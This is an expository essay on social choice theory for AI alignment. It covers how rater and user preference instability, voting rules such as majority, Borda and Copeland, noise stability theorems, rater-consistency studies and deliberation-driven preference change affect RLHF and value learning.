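Unlike a group, a person can think a conflict through. Nadia can decide what ten minutes of commuting is worth to her, and her assistant can use that figure. People in a group can talk, but they may understand each other perfectly and still want different things. A single user therefore has an advantage when the conflict is between considerations or moods, but much less of one when it is between what she wants at different times. Aneri can't discuss her career with the police officer she might become, whereas neighbors who disagree about a vacant lot can hold a meeting. A developer also can't assume that reflection explains a change of mind, since it accounted for few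 of the reversals that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong observed.

Later selves may also have more authority than earlier ones, because they remember holding the old values and have learned from experience. Voters aren't related to one another in this way. But a later self isn't always a better judge. In one of Pettigrew's cases, Bill, a lifelong atheist, is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't changed and that he is merely tempted to act against them.

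Later approval is even less reliable when the decision itself produced it. In a paper on nudges, Pettigrew discusses the worry that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. His weighted average doesn't remove this worry. For example, Bob hates conspiracy theories until the system makes him believe them. If the present Bob gets weight α and the later Bob gets 1 − α, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100α + 100(1 − α) and leaving him alone scores 10, so the system should show them if α is below 45%. The threshold is the same for Diana and her exercise, so the average treats the two cases alike unless the weights depend on how each later self came about.

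The system's choice determines which later version of Bob exists to be counted, whereas the electorate in an ordinary vote, such as a town referendum, is much the same whichever option wins. The single-user case is harder in this respect, though a system that many people share for years could also shape its future voters.

A person's past, present and future selves don't cast votes. Pettigrew counts this as an advantage, because his method uses the selves' true preferences and so leaves no room for tactical voting. An AI developer doesn't have access to those preferences. It has records of what a user said in the past and can ask the present user, but it can only forecast what the user will prefer later. Unlike voters, future selves can't correct a bad forecast or refuse to take part. A person also ordinarily needs no one's permission to set the weights among their own selves, whereas a developer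 that weights millions of people against one another needs some justification for doing so, which the analogy between selves and people doesn't supply.

The most important difference is compensation. If Nadia puts up with a long commute to save on rent, she gets the money. If two people outvote a third, the third may get nothing in return, and the analogy doesn't establish that overruling a person is as acceptable as overruling a mood. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) gives a reason to doubt that this contrast is absolute. On Parfit's view, psychological and physical connections make someone the same person over time, and these connections can be strong or weak. Where they are weak, we may regard a later self almost as someone else, whom an earlier promise may not bind. A sacrifice at 25 for oneself at 75 then looks a little more like a sacrifice for another person.

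Most of the instability that researchers have measured in people's answers about AI and moral choices appeared within a single sitting or over days or weeks, when the psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves are about as strong as they get. A rater who chose A on Monday and B on Thursday is plainly one person, who can gain on one day what they lose on the other from the developer's choice. So although Arrow's theorem applies to one person's conflicting rankings as much as to a town's, a developer who averages one user's changing preferences does much less harm to anyone than one who averages a population's.

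## Whether pooling many people magnifies or cancels instability

A developer who serves many people with one system has to combine answers from people who all waver. Combining the answers might magnify the wavering, because one person's change of mind can alter the result for everyone, or reduce it, because some people's changes offset other people's. The pooling test checks which of these happens, and for simple votes we can work out the answer.

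Suppose that a group votes between responses A and B today and again tomorrow, and that each person's answer flips between the two votes with probability e, independently of whether anyone else's does.

### Three raters

If e is 0.1, a developer who asks one rater the same question again tomorrow will get a different answer 10% of the time. With three raters, the chance of a different result depends on how divided they were the first time.

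If all three chose A today, B wins tomorrow only if at least two of them flip. The chance that exactly two flip is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, because there are three possible pairs. The chance that all three flip is 0.001, so a 3–0 majority reverses 2.8% of the time.

If the vote was 2–1 for A, then A wins again if both its supporters stay, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It also wins if exactly one of them flips and the dissenter switches to A, with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.018. So A wins again 82.8% of the time, and the majority reverses 17.2% of the time.

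Asking three people gives a steadier result than asking one if they agree, and a less steady one if they don't. Agreement among more people is steadier still: a unanimous vote reverses 0.9% of the time with five raters and 0.03% with eleven. The same arithmetic underlies the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) explains. If one of two options really is better, and each voter independently recognizes it more than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right. The theorem is a good reason to ask many raters whether a response contains a false claim, but it helps less with questions on which people's values differ, where divided votes are normal.

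### Large electorates

Suppose that every voter is equally likely to choose A or B today. As the number of voters grows, the chance that tomorrow's vote has a different winner approaches

$$\frac{\arccos(1-2e)}{\pi}$$

For groups of different sizes, the chances are as follows:

| Flip rate e | One person | Three people | Large electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 0.06 | 6% | 8.5% | 16% |
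| 0.10 | 10% | 13.6% | 20% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 24.8% | 30% |

O'Donnell (2014) derives the formula in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*. Each vote for A counts as +1 and each vote for B as −1, so A wins if the total is positive. With many independent voters, the totals on both days follow a bell curve. Most people vote the same way twice, so the two totals have correlation 1 − 2e. The formula gives the probability that two bell-curve quantities with that correlation have opposite signs.

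We can use a circle to find the chance that the total changes sign between today and tomorrow. We draw two arrows from the center, with an angle between them whose cosine is 1 − 2e, and pick a random direction. Today's total is positive if the random direction is within 90 degrees of the first arrow, and tomorrow's is positive if it is within 90 degrees of the second. The signs differ only if the direction falls in one of two wedges, each as wide as the angle between the arrows. If e is 0.1, the angle is about 37 degrees, and the two wedges cover about 20% of the circle.

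A huge, evenly split electorate is less steady than one person because its winning margin is tiny relative to its size. If 1,000 people vote at random, the typical gap between A and B is about 32 votes. If each person then has a 10% chance of switching, the gap typically changes by about 19. With 100,000 people, both numbers are ten times as large, so the winner is just as likely to change.

The kidney experiment by Keswani and colleagues found that people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time. At those rates, two answers from the same person would differ about 11–32% of the time, so e is about 0.11–0.32. With those values of e, the winner in a large, evenly split electorate would change 22–38% of the time.

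Few real questions split people so evenly, though. Suppose 1,000 voters split 600–400 for A and e is 0.1. On average, 540 of A's supporters stay and 40 of B's switch to A, so A gets 580 votes tomorrow. That total typically varies by about 9.5 votes, and A would have to fall short by more than eight times that much to lose, which is practically impossible. If the split is 520–480, A loses about 4% of the time, and if it is 510–490, nearly one time in five. With more voters, only closer splits are at risk. With a million voters, even a 50.1% majority would reverse less than 1% of the time.

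Instability affects a reward model more gradually than a vote, because a reward model assigns scores instead of picking a winner. A 10% flip rate turns a 60–40 split in favor of A into an average of 58–42, which reduces the reward gap from 0.41 to 0.32. After training at a strength of 10, the odds in favor of A are about 25 to 1 instead of 58 to 1. The trained model still nearly always gives A, but the flips have made the raters look less decided than they were.

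### The steadiest fair rule

With two options, majority rule is as steady as any fair rule can be. The precise version of this claim is the "majority is stablest" theorem. Researchers conjectured it in 2004 while studying how hard it is for computers to split a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. Mossel, O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz soon proved it in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*.

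The theorem assumes that voters choose independently and at random, with equal chances for each option. It covers rules that are balanced, meaning that each option is equally likely to win, and that give every voter little influence, meaning a small chance of deciding the result. Under majority rule with 1,000 voters, that chance is about 2.5% for each voter. According to the theorem, no such rule can reverse its result noticeably less often than majority rule does.

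Without the limit on influence, a dictatorship is more stable than majority rule. If one person's vote decides the result and that person flips 10% of the time, the result reverses 10% of the time, compared with about 20% for a majority vote among many people who each flip that often. O'Donnell points out that no balanced rule is more stable than a dictatorship.

If votes are again counted as +1 and −1, any voting rule for two options is a weighted sum of products of votes, some containing one person's vote and others several people's. A product of k votes has a correlation of (1 − 2e)<sup>k</sup> between one day and the next. If e is 0.1, that is 0.8 for a single vote but only 0.512 for a product of three, because a flip by any one of the three reverses the product's sign. A dictator's rule is a single vote, so its correlation is 0.8. Majority rule among three people has three-quarters of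 its squared weight on single votes and one-quarter on the product of all three. Its correlation is therefore 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.512 = 0.728, which gives the 13.6% reversal rate in the table.

Steadiness alone is a poor reason to choose a voting rule. A rule that always picks A, whatever the votes, never reverses. Heilman (2022) notes in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* that a rule under which the less popular option wins is exactly as steady as majority rule. Steadiness also doesn't require equal votes. *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) proves that, among rules that give no single voter much influence, only those close to weighted majorities come close to the limit on steadiness. In a weighted majority, some people's votes may count for more than others'. In an electorate of a million, majority rule would be about as steady if half the voters had ten votes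 each instead of one.

When several rules are fair on other grounds, a developer could reasonably choose the one with the steadiest results. But a rule's only input is the votes, so one that responds less to random flips also responds less to people who have changed their minds for good reasons.

Steadiness is most useful as a warning about voting in stages. Kalai (2018), in *Three Puzzles on Mathematics, Computation, and Games*, asks whether the American system of electoral votes is more vulnerable to counting errors than a simple majority. The formula can be applied twice to a simplified country where many large, equal districts each cast one vote for their local winner. If e is 0.1, the national winner reverses about 30% of the time in an evenly split electorate, compared with 20% under a simple majority.

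Adding more stages makes this worse. Kalai's example of a very sensitive rule puts voters in groups of three, takes the majority in each group, then groups those results in threes and repeats until one result remains. With seven rounds and 2,187 voters, the result reverses 39% of the time if e is 0.1. With enough rounds, today's result predicts tomorrow's hardly better than a coin toss, however small e is. A company that polled small teams of raters, then combined teams into offices and offices into regions, would be using a similar rule.

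### Three or more options

Heilman simulated elections with several candidates. Each voter submits a random ranking, and then some share of the ballots is replaced with new random rankings. The winner changes this often:

| Rule | 3 candidates, 1% of ballots replaced | 3 candidates, 10% replaced | 4 candidates, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places wins) | 6.6% | 20.9% | 25.1% |
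| Borda | 6.6% | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| Instant runoff | 7.8% | 22.5% | 29.5% |
| Copeland | 11.7% | 24.3% | 31.2% |

Replacing 10% of ballots changes the winner of a two-candidate majority vote 14.4% of the time. Adding options makes the outcome less stable under every rule in the table.

The difference between Borda and Copeland matters for RLHF, which ranks responses by Borda unless developers first take a majority vote on each pair. Those votes are meant to remove noise, but in Heilman's simulations they make the winner less stable. The difference in stability is largest when noise is low, and ties may be part of the reason. In a three-way cycle, each option wins one contest, so Copeland ranks all three equally. Mossel calculates that voters with uniformly random rankings produce such a cycle about 8.8% of the time. However, Heilman's simulations pick one winner from random rankings, whereas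 a reward model has to score many responses that people don't rank at random.

Heilman conjectures that Borda is the steadiest balanced, low-influence rule that never elects a candidate who would lose to every other one head to head. He proved that this follows from another conjecture, that plurality is the steadiest rule when people vote for just one of several candidates. *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026) proves the plurality conjecture for three candidates when the correlation between the original and altered votes is between −1/2 and 2/5. Even at 2/5, the top of that range, 40% of voters change their choice, so the proof doesn't cover the lower flip rates that experiments have usually found.

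Kalai's *Noise sensitivity and chaos in social choice theory* (2010) identifies voting rules that are "completely chaotic", meaning that all patterns of pairwise results become equally likely as the electorate grows, if voters rank the options at random. Three options give three pairwise contests and eight possible patterns, two of which are cycles, so the chance of a cycle under these rules approaches 25%. Under majority rule it is about 9%. With four options, only 24 of the 64 patterns are consistent rankings, so the chance of a cycle under the chaotic rules approaches 62.5%.

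The rules that do this are those that are very sensitive to noise when choosing between two options, such as repeated majorities of three. Majority rule isn't chaotic in this sense, but it isn't fully predictable either, because with random voters every pattern keeps some minimum chance of occurring, however many people vote.

These results describe random electorates, and Kalai calls the assumption that everyone votes at random with equal probability "far from realistic". He suggests comparing the theory with poll-based election forecasts, some of which estimate the chance of a recount. The equivalent for AI would be to ask a large group the same questions twice and count how many collective results change.

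### Shifts that move everyone the same way

Adding more people may not help if their flips aren't independent. Suppose 52% of an electorate prefers A and 48% prefers B, and a new wording leads one in twenty of A's supporters to choose B but moves none of B's supporters. B then wins with 50.6%, whether there are a thousand voters or a million. By contrast, if a million voters split 52–48 and each flips independently 10% of the time, A's average share falls only to 51.6%, and the chance that B wins is negligible.

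The danger of instability is greatest when many people respond to the same thing. Kalai's *Thoughts on Noise and Quantum Computation* describes an election in which voters react to signals that influence many of them together. Random errors in counting the votes hardly ever change the result, because correlated votes tend to produce wide margins. But small random changes in the signals can easily change it. A chatbot's wording, a news story or a widely used assistant could act as such a signal.

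The harm from a reversal also depends on how many people it affects. Suppose that 1,000 people prefer A to B by 520 to 480, and that each gives one answer, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. If each person gets an assistant set to match that answer, about 100 people get the wrong one. If the group votes on one shared assistant, B wins by mistake about 4% of the time. That mistake gives 40 fewer people the assistant they prefer, so instability reduces the number who get it by an average of 0.04 × 40, or 1.6 people. The shared assistant disappoints 480 people even when every answer is right, but that is because they were outvoted, not because their preferences are unstable.

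If the wording instead moves 5% of A's supporters, separate assistants would be wrong for 26 people, while the shared assistant would satisfy 40 fewer people than it should. Pooling magnifies the harm here, but only to a limited extent. A two-option majority vote reverses only if the number of people who switch is more than half the winning margin, so the net number of people who lose out is always less than twice the number who switched. This count ignores how much each person cares.

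The limit doesn't hold for three or more options. In the example with 23 voters, suppose one of the two who ranked C, B, A really preferred B to C and swapped them by accident, which made C the Borda winner instead of B. Then 14 people really prefer B to C and 9 prefer C to B, so one person's slip leaves five more people worse off than better off.

The effect of pooling therefore depends on the kind of instability. Pooling largely cancels independent wavering, even in close votes, if we judge by the number of people affected. It preserves shifts that people share and can magnify them when the vote is close. A developer needs to know which kind the raters' answers contain, and can't learn this from the number of answers.

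### Whether the answers are preferences at all

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether raters' answers reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. They write that "measurement validity is logically prior to preference aggregation". Their target includes researchers who want to represent disagreement more fairly, since they too usually assume that the answers are preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of answer, and give examples of each from people who rated the same chatbot response more than once on a 100-point scale:

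| Kind of answer | What the rater is doing | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without having a preference | Rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forming a judgment from whatever stands out at the time | Rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87, and another time 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
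| Measurement artifact | Misreading the response or the task | Rated a reply that just repeated the user's words 47, and another time 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | Expressing real values or tastes, perhaps loosely | Rated a reply agreeing with a political statement 63, and another time 85 | Use it for training |

They don't want developers to discard every inconsistent answer. They think it can be defensible to train on a weak preference, such as that of someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts. They also warn that consistency checks miss some problems. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may be consistent while answering different questions.

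One of their two datasets, PRISM, contains people's ratings of chatbot responses in their own conversations. The other, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful it would be for an AI system to help with each of 150 requests, many of them deliberately chosen to be borderline. In both datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. The typical participant's scores differed by that much on 56% of similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

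For PRISM, they then narrowed the search to identical responses to identical prompts from the same model, and found 44 cases in which the ratings differed by 15 to 90 points. They classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference. The 57% applies only to these cases, in which people had contradicted themselves, and not to all ratings. They also had to judge whether a reasonable person could have a preference about each response.

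PluriHarms compared requests that meant much the same thing but used different words. Two of these pairs show that pooling can cancel instability or preserve it. For a pair asking how to find security weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, but their changes offset one another, and the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. For a pair asking for dangerous instructions about a nuclear reactor, a similar share of raters, 24%, gave scores more than 30 points apart, but more of the changes went in the same direction, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Only one of the reactor requests mentioned ignoring alarms, so some raters may have been responding to a real difference.

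### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority's harm label on 18.6% of requests and moves average ratings by about 13 points out of 100. If so, inconsistent raters change many of the labels developers use for safety training.

The paper's more detailed results suggest a smaller effect. They come from repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful (a rating above 50). Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 labels, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The headline figure of 18.7% seems to add these two comparisons together, for 28 changed labels. Removing the less consistent half would reverse only about 11% of labels. Similarly, 13 points is the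 gap between the two halves' average ratings, and dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The study's measure of inconsistency can also count real differences between requests as instability. No one was asked the same question twice. Instead, the study grouped requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of requests. Someone who rates three privacy requests 20, 50 and 90 looks inconsistent, though that person may have noticed that one request was harmless and another dangerous. PluriHarms contains requests of deliberately varied severity, so this could happen often.

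On this measure, less consistent raters were also more permissive, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is not "symmetric noise around a common mean". The correlation could arise because people who answer carelessly tend to give lower ratings, or because people who consider each request separately find more of them acceptable.

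Some instability in the labels comes from which raters are chosen, not from changing preferences. Suppose that 55% of a large pool of raters consider a request harmful. A majority of five randomly chosen raters will label it harmful only about 59% of the time, even if each rater would always give the same answer. Developers who pay five people per item will get unreliable labels on close questions, and PluriHarms has unusually many close questions.

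### Bad pooling or bad inputs

The ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for "Hello" all came from one person. An assistant trained for that person alone would have learned from the same meaningless scores, so the fault is in the ratings themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that personalization doesn't avoid the problem, since developers first need to know whether a person has stable preferences to personalize to. This supports the parity reply.

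Pooling can cancel meaningless answers when they are random, but not when they all favor the same response. Suppose that 30% of raters have no opinion about two responses, A and B, and the rest prefer A by 60–40. If the raters with no opinion choose at random, A gets 57% of the votes and wins. If they all pick whichever response appears first, and B always appears first, A gets only 42% and loses, even though the raters and the voting rule are the same.

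With many raters, the developer can prevent this without asking extra questions by showing A first to half of them and B first to the other half, which brings A back to 57%. With only one user, the developer would have to ask the same question twice, and the user might remember the first answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a similar method for testing wording, in which different raters see different versions of the same item. They also suggest repeating some items for each rater. On a job with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a cost of $5,000.

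Ghafouri and colleagues are right that no aggregation rule can recover preferences that nobody had. But developers can't leave every question of fairness until they have finished measuring preferences, because deciding which answers are valid also decides whose answers count. Removing the more permissive half of the raters would remove noise if they were guessing, but if they were distinguishing mild requests from serious ones, it would remove a considered view about harm and make the AI system refuse more often. Asking the same people to rate the same requests again would help tell these cases apart, since people who were guessing would be unlikely to give the same pattern of ratings twice.

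## Preferences that depend on the voting rule or on other voters

Asking raters the same question twice can catch people who were guessing, but it can't show how they would have answered under a different voting rule or after hearing what the other voters thought. Instability that depends on the voting rule or on other voters is the only kind that requires a group, so it is the most likely source of an objection to voting that doesn't apply to value learning in general.

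Sometimes the voting process changes how people vote but not what they prefer. *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory* (Mackie 2006) gives an example with three voters whose rankings (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B) form a cycle. They vote on A against B, and then on the winner against C. If everyone votes honestly, A wins the first round and then loses to C, the last choice of the voter who ranks A first. If that voter backs B in the first round instead, B wins both rounds. The voter's ranking is the same in both cases, so anyone who knew it could still use it to judge the result. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every voting rule with at least three possible winners, except a dictatorship, sometimes rewards a misleading vote like this one.

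It is harder to judge a result when the process changes what people want.

### The snapshot reply

Denis's reply to Buchanan is a quick answer to the claim that changing preferences undermine social choice theory. Arrow's theorem applies to whatever rankings people have when they decide, wherever those rankings came from.

The reply also covers preferences that change through discussion, because in most organizations people still rank the options differently after talking, and somebody has to combine their rankings. In 1986 the philosopher Jon Elster described the hope that rational discussion "would tend to produce unanimous preferences", which would make voting unnecessary. But List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, notes that very few real organizations decide by pure consensus, the Quakers being a common example. List cites the political theorist David van Mill,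 who pointed out that a fairly open discussion may leave people with the rankings that cause cycles. Organizers could prevent this by restricting the discussion, but too many restrictions would undermine the freedom and equality that make its results legitimate.

The voting rule can matter even when there is a correct answer to find. *A model of deliberative and aggregative democracy* (Perote-Peña and Piggins, 2013) assumes that one ranking of three options is objectively right, so even a unanimous group can be wrong. People who are right about a pair of options keep their view and may persuade others whose rankings are similar enough to their own. If people listen only to those who almost completely agree with them, discussion may change nothing. If they listen more widely, the group can reach the right choice from almost any starting point, but only with a suitable voting rule and a careful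 plan for who talks to whom and in what order.

The snapshot reply therefore answers the claim that preferences change too much for Arrow's theorem to apply. But it assumes that each person's rankings at a given moment don't depend on which voting rule the group uses.

### Rules that shape the preferences they count

Let P(f) be the preference profile that people end up with when they know that voting rule f will decide. If preferences are exogenous, P(f) is the same for every f. In 1951, Arrow worried about the case where P(f) depends on f.

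Suppose that nine people are choosing how a chatbot, which nobody has used yet, should handle disputed political questions. It could argue for the answer with the best support (A), set out each side (B), or decline to discuss the matter (C). The group talks before it votes. Under plurality, which counts only first places, B has two supporters and seems unable to win. The discussion therefore centers on A and C, and A's supporters win over both of B's. Under the Borda count, B starts with 11 points to A's 10 and C's 6. Everyone takes B seriously, and two of A's supporters come to prefer it.

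| Ranking | People before discussion | After discussion under plurality | After discussion under Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Plurality elects A and Borda elects B. The preferences that plurality produced favor A over B by six votes to three, while those that Borda produced favor B over A by seven to two. Judged by the preferences it produced, each rule chose well and the other would have chosen badly. Nobody voted tactically, and nobody is lying about what they now want.

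The group could fall back on its starting rankings, which favor B by five votes to four. But people formed those rankings before hearing any arguments, so anyone who values discussion has a reason to trust them less. Landwehr points out in *Rational Choice, Deliberative Democracy, And Preference Transformation* that if discussion changed every preference, there would be no standard outside the process for judging its results.

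Landwehr's solution is to distinguish preferences for particular options from the more basic preferences behind them. Someone who wants a long life may prefer fresh vegetables, then switch to frozen ones on learning that they contain more vitamins. The wish for a long life stays the same and explains why the switch was sensible. Similarly, if all nine people want the chatbot to leave users better informed, they can ask whether A or B does this, and the answer doesn't depend on the voting rule. This works only if the basic preference is the same under both rules and is relevant to the choice. Landwehr adds that people are less likely to discover they were misled when the manipulation affects their more abstract preferences.

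### What Arrow's conditions compare

Some of Arrow's conditions, such as Pareto, can be checked on one profile at a time, but independence compares two. If each person ranks A and B the same way in both profiles, the group must also rank them the same way in both, however much people's opinions of C differ between the profiles. Positive responsiveness, one of the four conditions from which Kenneth May derived majority rule for two options in 1952, also compares profiles. It requires, for example, that if a vote is tied and one person switches to A, A wins.

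These comparisons keep the rule fixed and change the preferences. To compare two rules, theorists usually apply both to the same profile. That makes sense when the rules don't affect preferences, but when they do, it can miss the most important difference between the rules. In the chatbot example, plurality and Borda both pick A from the profile that forms after discussion under plurality, and both pick B from the one that forms under Borda. Testing the rules on either profile would therefore suggest that the choice between them doesn't matter, even though it decides whether the chatbot argues or sets out both sides.

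One way to recover the missing difference is to treat the discussion and the vote as a single longer rule. Let P₀ be the starting profile, and let D<sub>f</sub> be the function that turns it into the profile people have after a discussion under rule f. The whole process is then

$$F(P_0) = f(D_f(P_0))$$

The plurality version of F gives A for the starting rankings and the Borda version gives B, so the two processes no longer look alike. But F also takes a profile and returns a collective result. If it accepts every starting profile and returns a full ranking, Arrow's theorem applies to it, and the snapshot reply is right again.

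But there is less reason to want F to meet Arrow's conditions. Suppose everyone prefers A to B at the start, and the discussion reveals that A would regularly mislead people. The Pareto condition, applied to the starting rankings, would still require the group to rank A above B. Arrow's theorem still holds mathematically for endogenous preferences, but breaking one of its conditions may not be a flaw in a rule.

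*Endogenous Preferences*, by the economist Samuel Bowles (1998), argues that markets and other economic institutions also shape what people want, and that we can't coherently evaluate new policies without allowing for this. If Bowles is right, giving everyone a separate assistant and letting them shop around would avoid dependence on a voting rule, but people's preferences would still depend on the institution meant to serve them.

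### Parties and their voters

Gerber and Jackson (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences and the Study of Institutions*, looked for this kind of influence in American elections. They studied voters' attitudes to civil rights between 1956 and 1964 and to the Vietnam War between 1968 and 1972, periods when the parties' positions shifted a great deal. In 1964, for example, a Democratic president signed the Civil Rights Act and the Republicans nominated a senator who had voted against it. Gerber and Jackson found that the relationship between people's party and their views changed at about the same time as the parties' positions, and they took this to suggest that the electoral process helps shape voters' preferences.

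In their Bayesian model, people start with a degree of belief and adjust it as evidence comes in. A party's position could count as evidence. Suppose a loyal Democrat thinks there is a 40% chance that a proposed law is good, and believes the party is twice as likely to support a good law as a bad one. The starting odds that the law is good are 2 to 3. When the party supports the law, the odds double to 4 to 3, a probability of about 57%. The voter now favors the law, having learned only that the party supports it.

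The timing alone doesn't prove that parties changed anyone's mind. The link between party and opinion would also change if people kept their opinions and moved to the party that shared them, or if events such as the war changed both. The study doesn't compare voting rules. A voting rule may still indirectly affect what voters want, if it affects which parties survive and voters take cues from those parties. Mackie notes that plurality voting, for example, tends to discourage more than two serious candidates.

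### The same circle with one person

A method can also produce preferences that support its own result when there is only one person and no vote. Psychologists have studied an example involving gambles since the early 1970s. When offered a 90% chance of $10 or a 10% chance of $90, many people choose the likely $10. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble, many of the same people put a higher price on the one that could pay $90.

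If Ravi does this, an assistant that learns from his choices will get him the safer gamble, and one that learns from his prices will get him the riskier one. He will confirm that he would choose the safer gamble and that the riskier one is worth more to him. Each method therefore looks right by its own test and wrong by the other's, as with plurality and Borda.

Ravi's case is easier to deal with because a developer can collect both of his answers, show him that they conflict, and ask which he stands by, although the wording of that question might influence him too. Once the nine people have had the discussion that plurality encourages, they can't return to their starting point and have the one that Borda would have encouraged. A second, randomly chosen group could show only what usually happens under Borda.

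Bob, in Carroll and colleagues' example, is in much the same position as the nine. He approves of the conspiracy theories because the system showed them to him, and he can't consult the version of himself who never saw them. The circle can therefore arise without a vote, though one of its causes is specific to voting, because only people who decide together can have their preferences changed by the rule or by the other voters.

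Ordinary RLHF leaves little room for preferences to change in this way, because raters compare responses alone, without knowing how the developer will combine their answers or what anyone else chose. The risk is greater in juries, citizens' panels, and the negotiations over norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to preference-matching, because these bring people together so that they will influence one another. Some of the main alternatives to anonymous vote-counting are therefore more vulnerable to this problem than vote-counting itself.

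### A theorem about changing minds

If discussion changes rankings, we can ask what rules it could follow. List (2011), in *Group communication and the transformation of judgments*, treats a discussion as a function. It takes everyone's views beforehand and returns everyone's views afterwards, and they need not agree at the end. The theorem covers judgments about any sufficiently connected set of claims, including rankings of three or more options. For rankings, it uses five conditions:

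- Universal domain: people may start with any rankings.
- Rationality: each person finishes with a complete ranking that has no cycles.
- Consensus preservation: if everyone starts with the same ranking, everyone keeps it.
- Minimal relevance: for each person there is at least one case in which starting with a different ranking would have left them with a different final ranking.
- Pairwise independence: each person's final order of A and B depends only on how people ordered A and B at the start.

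With two options and an odd number of people, these five conditions are easy to meet, for instance if everyone adopts the majority's view. List proves that with three or more options, the only function that meets all five is the one under which nobody ever changes their mind.

The proof applies Arrow's theorem to each person separately. For one member of the group, Priya, the discussion turns everyone's starting rankings into a single final ranking, so it works like an aggregation rule. It works for any profile, gives her a consistent ranking, and satisfies independence. It also satisfies Pareto. If everyone starts with A above B, then by independence Priya's final order of A and B must be the same as if everyone had started with one identical ranking that put A above B. In that case, by consensus preservation, she would keep A above B.

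By Arrow's theorem, this rule must be a dictatorship, so Priya always ends up with one particular person's starting ranking. List calls this person her opinion leader. If the leader were somebody else, Priya's own starting ranking would never affect her final ranking, which minimal relevance forbids. Priya must therefore be her own leader and keep the ranking she started with, and the same goes for everyone else.

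Real discussions do change minds, so they must break at least one of the conditions. List considers giving up each in turn:

- Without universal domain, people can all defer to the majority, provided that their starting rankings are similar enough to avoid cycles. But the purpose of a discussion is often to deal with people who differ a lot.
- If people may finish without an opinion on some questions, each person can keep only the views that everyone in their circle shares. They might then drop opinions but would never gain any.
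- Dropping consensus preservation hardly helps, because the theorem still holds without it on slightly stronger assumptions about how the claims are connected.
- Without minimal relevance, people can copy someone else's views, which makes sense only if they have reason to think that person is an expert.

Independence is the easiest to give up. In a good discussion, what people learn about one option often bears on the others. You might prefer a chatbot that sets out both sides (A) to one that argues for an answer (B). Then you hear from people who want the chatbot to decline to answer (C), because even a balanced summary can make a false claim look respectable. Their reason for ranking C first could change your preference between A and B.

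Giving up independence lets people gain by misrepresenting their views. List describes three experts on climate change. The first thinks that emissions are above a certain level, that emissions above that level will cause a temperature rise of at least 1.5°C by 2030, and so that the rise will happen. The second agrees about the level of emissions but thinks they won't cause the rise. The third accepts the causal claim but thinks emissions are below that level. Suppose that after talking, everyone adopts the majority view on emissions and on the causal claim, and then draws the logical conclusion. All three now expect the temperature rise, which two of them had rejected. The second expert can prevent this by pretending to think that emissions are below the level. That becomes the majority view, and everyone ends up rejecting the forecast.

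The theorem gives reason to doubt that a group could avoid Arrow's problem by talking instead of voting, because each person who takes other people's views into account has to combine them and so faces the same obstacle individually. Requiring every discussion to end in agreement would not help. List shows that if deliberation always produced agreement and also met universal domain, rationality, consensus preservation and independence, everyone would have to copy the same leader's preferences.

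The model assumes that starting views fully determine final ones. In real discussions, final views also depend on luck, on who speaks first, and on facts nobody knew at the start.

### How a shared order removes cycles

Discussion could make voting easier without producing agreement. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, argued that discussion can promote the conditions under which majority voting gives meaningful results. The most studied of these conditions is single-peakedness. A group's rankings are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that each person has a favorite and likes the others less the farther they are from it in either direction.

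In an example from List and colleagues, coal power is cheap and dirty, wind power is clean and expensive, and natural gas is in between. If everyone sees the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, people who like coal best and people who like wind best will both put gas second, so nobody will rank gas last. People can still disagree as strongly as before about which to build.

Such rankings can't produce a majority cycle. Suppose two people like coal best, one likes gas best and two like wind best. If they line up by favorite, from coal to wind, the gas supporter is in the middle. Gas beats coal by three votes to two, because the gas supporter and both wind supporters prefer it. It also beats wind by three to two, because the gas supporter and both coal supporters prefer it. With any odd number of people, the middle person's favorite beats every other option. If some options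 are removed, the rest keep their order, so one of them still beats all the others, whereas a cycle needs a set of options in which none does.

Majority rule then satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except universal domain, and it gives nobody a reason to vote tactically.

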